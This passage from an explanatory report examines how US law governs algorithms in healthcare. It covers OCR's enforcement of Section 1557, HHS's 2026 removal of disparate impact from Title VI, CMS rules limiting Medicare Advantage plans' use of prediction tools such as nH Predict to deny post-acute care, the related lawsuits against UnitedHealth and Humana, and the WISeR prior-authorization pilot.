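OCR's most relevant work came before § 92.210. During the Covid-19 pandemic, states wrote "crisis standards of care", guidelines for deciding who gets ventilators and other treatment when there is not enough for everyone. Some ranked patients in ways that counted against disabled or older people. After OCR investigated complaints, six states revised their guidelines. Most of the guidelines were written criteria rather than software, but they would meet the definition of a patient care decision support tool. The revisions show that OCR can get a harmful tool changed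 through negotiation. However, the guidelines were public, and a biased score inside a hospital's software is much harder for an outsider to find.

More recent announcements concern other subjects. Entries from June and July 2026 in HHS's *OCR News Releases & Bulletins* cover two ransomware settlements, a court ruling and the change to Title VI. HHS (2026) reports that in September OCR found that Duke University's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions. These announcements are too few to rule out a case about an algorithm, but they suggest that OCR is focusing on other issues.

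### The 2025 court ruling and the 2026 change to Title VI

On 22 October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. It held that HHS had exceeded its authority by extending the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), HHS did not list § 92.210 among the affected provisions and stated that the rest of the rule remains in force. The ruling may still narrow what "sex" means in § 92.210, so a complaint that a tool disadvantages transgender patients would now be difficult to bring under that section.

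The change to Title VI could matter more. On 23 July 2026 HHS announced that it was removing disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, with immediate effect and without first taking public comments. It deleted a ban on criteria and methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour or national origin, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The Department of Justice (2025) had made a similar change to its own regulations seven months earlier. Both changes followed an order by President Trump to end disparate impact liability as far as possible.

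HHS argued that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, and that the old rules had pushed hospitals and universities towards "racial balancing" to avoid trouble with regulators. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intent. Rosenbaum (2026) had already criticised the Justice Department's version in *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, arguing that the law forbids "discrimination" without mentioning intent, and that the officials who wrote the first regulations, soon after Congress passed it, took it to cover effects too. The change also leaves a gap in enforcement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so only federal agencies could act on it.

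Whether the change extends to Section 1557 is unclear. HHS did not mention Section 1557 in its announcement, and LeadingAge describes the change as limited to Title VI. Rosenbaum considers disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557 in its own right. But Section 1557 takes its protection against racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that HHS narrowed both when it cut back the Title VI regulations.

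The kidney equation would be open to challenge under either meaning, because it treats patients differently by race on its face, and the duties in (b) and (c) apply to it without any finding of disparate impact. The cost score would be harder to challenge under the narrower meaning, because OCR would have to show that a hospital used it intending to disadvantage Black patients, and nothing in the 2019 study suggests that any hospital did. Claims about age and disability, like those over the pandemic guidelines, rest on other statutes that the July rule did not change.

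## Medicare Advantage: algorithms in decisions to deny coverage

Section 1557 forbids insurers from discriminating, but an insurer can also wrongly deny care without discriminating. CMS's rules for Medicare Advantage address this by limiting the grounds on which a plan may refuse to pay, whether or not it uses software to decide. By 2023 these plans had more than 30 million members, over half of the people eligible for Medicare, and 58% of those members were in plans run by UnitedHealthcare, Humana or CVS.

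### What a plan gains from a refusal

Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and other providers for the care they deliver. A Medicare Advantage plan receives a fixed sum for each member and pays for care out of that, so it has more left when it pays for less care.

Medicare Advantage plans can save especially large amounts on post-acute care, the treatment that follows a hospital stay. In 2022, traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility and about $1,907 for 30 days of care at home, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Plans negotiate their own prices, but at these prices a plan would save more than $12,000 by sending a patient home instead of to a nursing facility.

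Some of that saving may be harmless. Congress wanted private plans to contain costs, and some studies have found that Medicare Advantage members use less post-acute care with equal or better results. But most of those studies use data from 2018 or earlier, before the largest rise in refusals, and a fixed payment rewards a plan for cutting necessary care as well as unnecessary care.

### A stay that ended on day 17

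The subcommittee described a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019. The contractor naviHealth managed the patient's post-acute care, and UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020. A naviHealth document appears to show that its prediction tool, nH Predict, projected a 16.6-day stay based on the experience of "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

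A plan that ends coverage sends the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. The patient can then leave, pay for the care, or appeal. If the patient files a fast appeal to keep nursing facility coverage, the plan has to prove its decision was correct and explain in detail why the patient no longer qualifies.

Medicare covers a stay in a nursing facility if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only there. The average stay of similar patients does not show whether a particular patient meets that test. If the tool predicts the same length of stay for two patients, one who now needs therapy only twice a week does not qualify, but one who still needs daily skilled nursing may. If the prediction is the median stay for similar patients, about half of them will need longer.

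### The April 2023 rule

CMS (2023) issued rule CMS-4201-F on 5 April 2023, and it applies to coverage from 1 January 2024. Its main provisions on coverage criteria are in 42 CFR 422.101. They limit how a plan may make coverage decisions, so they apply whether the plan uses a doctor with a checklist or a machine learning model.

A plan must use traditional Medicare's criteria for the benefits that it covers. The criteria come from statutes, regulations, national coverage decisions, and the local coverage decisions that apply in the plan's area. If a hospital patient's doctor orders care in a skilled nursing facility and the patient meets the criteria, the plan cannot insist on cheaper care at home.

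A plan may write internal coverage criteria only where Medicare's are "not fully established". It must publish its criteria and base them on widely used treatment guidelines or good clinical research. If it adds a criterion to interpret a general Medicare provision, it must also show that the clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh the harms, including harm from delayed care.

When deciding whether care is medically necessary, a plan must consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before the plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the decision.

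Medicare Advantage plans already had a basic duty to match traditional Medicare's coverage before the rule. The rule clarified what that duty required and added new checks, including a committee in each plan that reviews its prior authorization policies every year. It also barred plans from approving care in advance and later refusing to pay for it as unnecessary, except for good cause or where there is reliable evidence of fraud.

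### What the February 2024 memo added

Insurers asked CMS whether the rule prevented them from using algorithms or AI in coverage decisions. CMS replied in a memo of 6 February 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), that plans may use software to assist with these decisions but are responsible for making sure the software follows the rules.

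The memo addresses cases like the 17-day stay. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but it cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone. Before it sends the notice, it must reassess the patient and find that the patient no longer needs that level of care. A plan also cannot rely on an algorithm alone to refuse a hospital admission or downgrade it to an observation stay, which Medicare treats as outpatient care.

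CMS also said that a plan's published criteria are fixed, so AI cannot change them over time, and that a predictive tool cannot apply internal criteria the plan has not published. This could be a serious obstacle for a model trained on past refusals, which may learn patterns that nobody has written down as criteria. CMS added that software "should only be used to ensure fidelity" with published internal criteria. That is hard to reconcile with CMS allowing software to predict a length of stay, since a prediction is not a coverage criterion.

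On discrimination, CMS reminded plans of Section 1557 and wrote that they should check a tool for bias before they start using it.

Much of the memo repeated earlier guidance, as DLA Piper's *CMS issues FAQ to Medicare Advantage organizations* (2024) pointed out. CMS had already told insurers in 2023 to base decisions on the patient's circumstances and not to use software that ignores them, according to Becker's *Feds to limit predictive tools for Medicare Advantage*. The memo's main addition was to apply this principle to particular uses, especially predicting a nursing home stay. It interpreted the 2023 rule without amending it, so a plan that ignored the memo would be penalised for breaking the rule.

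Under the memo, naviHealth could not have ended coverage on day 17 solely because of the projection, but it could have used the projection to schedule a reassessment for day 16. CMS set no minimum standard for how thorough the reassessment must be and did not require the reviewer to examine the patient's records before seeing the prediction.

### How often plans refuse care

The clearest evidence of wrongful refusals comes from the HHS Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, whose 2022 review the subcommittee summarised. The office checked a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019 against Medicare's coverage rules. It found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met the rules, which would amount to 84,812 wrongful refusals over the full year. Refusing transfers to post-acute facilities was among the most common errors. Insurers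 had often claimed that cheaper care would be enough.

In 2022, plans received more than 46 million prior authorization requests and refused about 3.4 million (7.4%) in whole or in part. Patients appealed fewer than 10% of those refusals, but plans reversed the vast majority of the ones that were appealed. This suggests that many patients who never appealed would have won, though probably a smaller share than among those who did, because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal strong cases.

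The subcommittee's majority staff obtained separate figures for post-acute care from the three largest insurers, along with more than 280,000 pages of documents. The figures for UnitedHealthcare show why the overall rate can mislead:

| Share of UnitedHealthcare's prior authorization requests refused | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
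| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

UnitedHealthcare's refusals for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold while its overall refusal rate, the only one that insurers had to report publicly, barely changed. In 2022, CVS refused post-acute requests at about three times its overall rate, and Humana at more than 16 times its own. Refusal rates can differ between kinds of care because the criteria differ. But the criteria do not explain UnitedHealthcare's increase, because those for skilled nursing facilities had changed little since 2019, apart from some that CMS temporarily relaxed during the pandemic.

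All of these figures are from before January 2024, when the 2023 rule began to apply. They show why CMS might have wanted the rule, but they can't show whether it worked.

### How much of this is due to algorithms

The figures in the table are weak evidence about nH Predict because they cover requests for admission, whereas the tool's best-documented use is to predict how long a patient will stay once admitted. The subcommittee published no comparable figures on how often plans ended stays early, where the prediction would matter most.

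There is some evidence that naviHealth also used the tool for admissions. A January 2022 presentation described a naviHealth coordinator who "completes nH Predict" to find the best place for a hospital patient to recover. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions.

The subcommittee linked the rise in nursing facility refusals to naviHealth because 2022 was naviHealth's first full year managing these requests for UnitedHealthcare. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, and the figures do not show the effect of each.

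There is better evidence about a different UnitedHealthcare tool, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. In early 2021, a company committee heard that the tool had sped up reviews and increased denials in tests. According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to unfavorable evidence that the first review had missed. That may be true, but the minutes cite no outside check. The committee tentatively approved the tool the following month.

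A tool that can only approve requests may still affect refusals. For example, CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it approved too many requests that the company thought should be refused. A stricter setting sends more of those requests to human reviewers, who can refuse them. In 2021 CVS also began using AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, but within seven months it projected savings of more than $77 million over three years from an expanded version.

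Humana's refusals may have risen for reasons other than automation. Its refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat very ill patients for extended periods, grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after the company held training sessions on how to review such requests. The subcommittee could not establish how far Humana used automation in its refusals. An insurer can refuse more care by instructing its reviewers differently, so a rule aimed only at AI would miss part of the problem.

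### The insurers' reply

All three insurers told the subcommittee that their automated tools could only approve requests, and that physicians made any final refusal on medical grounds. naviHealth described nH Predict as an aid to discharge planning and its predictions as "estimates only".

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. They send doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, called medical directors, who review each patient's clinical information and decide.

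If this account is accurate, naviHealth meets the requirement for a qualified reviewer, but that leaves open how much the prediction influences the people who make the decision. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that UnitedHealth's performance goals for staff included keeping closely to the algorithm's recommendations. A coordinator with such a goal would have a reason to refer a patient for possible denial when the predicted date arrived, and the physician would then see only the cases the coordinator had selected. For this reason, the subcommittee recommended that CMS extend the duties of each plan's review committee to stop predictive tools from unduly influencing human reviewers.

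### The UnitedHealth and Humana lawsuits

Members of UnitedHealthcare plans and the estates of deceased members sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse care. The judge dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not on whether it followed CMS's rules.

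In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on the tool's design goals, its expected benefits and whether the company intended it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company must also disclose its AI review board's work on the tool, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended post-acute care. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. The court also accepted the company's evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, so the tool cannot account for refusals at those facilities, which are included in the 22.7% figure.

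The plaintiffs want to represent everyone refused benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify that class. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. One of the plaintiffs' arguments is that members overpaid for their plans. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026), they objected that the new defence came far too late.

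A similar case against Humana is under way in Kentucky. In August 2025 the judge allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, and breach of contract and good faith to proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025). They allege that Humana failed to tell members that it used AI in coverage decisions. The *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gives the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask for class certification, with further arguments due until April 2027. Neither court has yet decided whether an algorithm caused wrongful refusals.

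### Audits and the abandoned AI proposal

CMS planned to enforce the 2023 rule through expanded audits in 2024, covering plans with about 88% of Medicare Advantage members. Physicians would re-examine refused requests, and auditors would check that plans published their internal criteria, used qualified reviewers and had set up the required committees. These checks could expose a wrongful refusal whatever its cause, but those listed in the CMS memo did not include testing the software or measuring how often reviewers departed from its predictions.

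In November 2024 CMS proposed a regulation specifically on AI in Medicare Advantage. The proposal, published in the Federal Register on 10 December, would have required plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system made the decision, and to ensure that their AI complied with existing bans on discrimination. Because it was mainly about discrimination, it would have done little about a tool that cut every patient's stay too short.

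CMS left the AI provision out of its final rule in April 2025. It acknowledged broad interest in regulating AI and said it would consider whether to make rules on the subject later.

### WISeR: prior authorization in traditional Medicare

In January 2026 CMS introduced AI-assisted prior authorization into traditional Medicare, where prior authorization had been uncommon. The pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began with 13 services in six states and runs until the end of 2031. CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. But the private companies that review the requests earn money from the spending they avert, which gives them an incentive similar to a Medicare Advantage plan's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for CMS's records and published about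 1,000 pages of them. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved (EFF, 2026). CMS's target was to reply within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. The companies earn nothing from refusals that patients overturn on appeal, but poor scores for speed and accuracy reduce their payments by only 5–10%. The figures do not show how many refusals were wrong or how far AI influenced them. In May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating the pilot to Congress for review, and by July a resolution to cancel it was on the Senate's calendar, according to HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* (2026).
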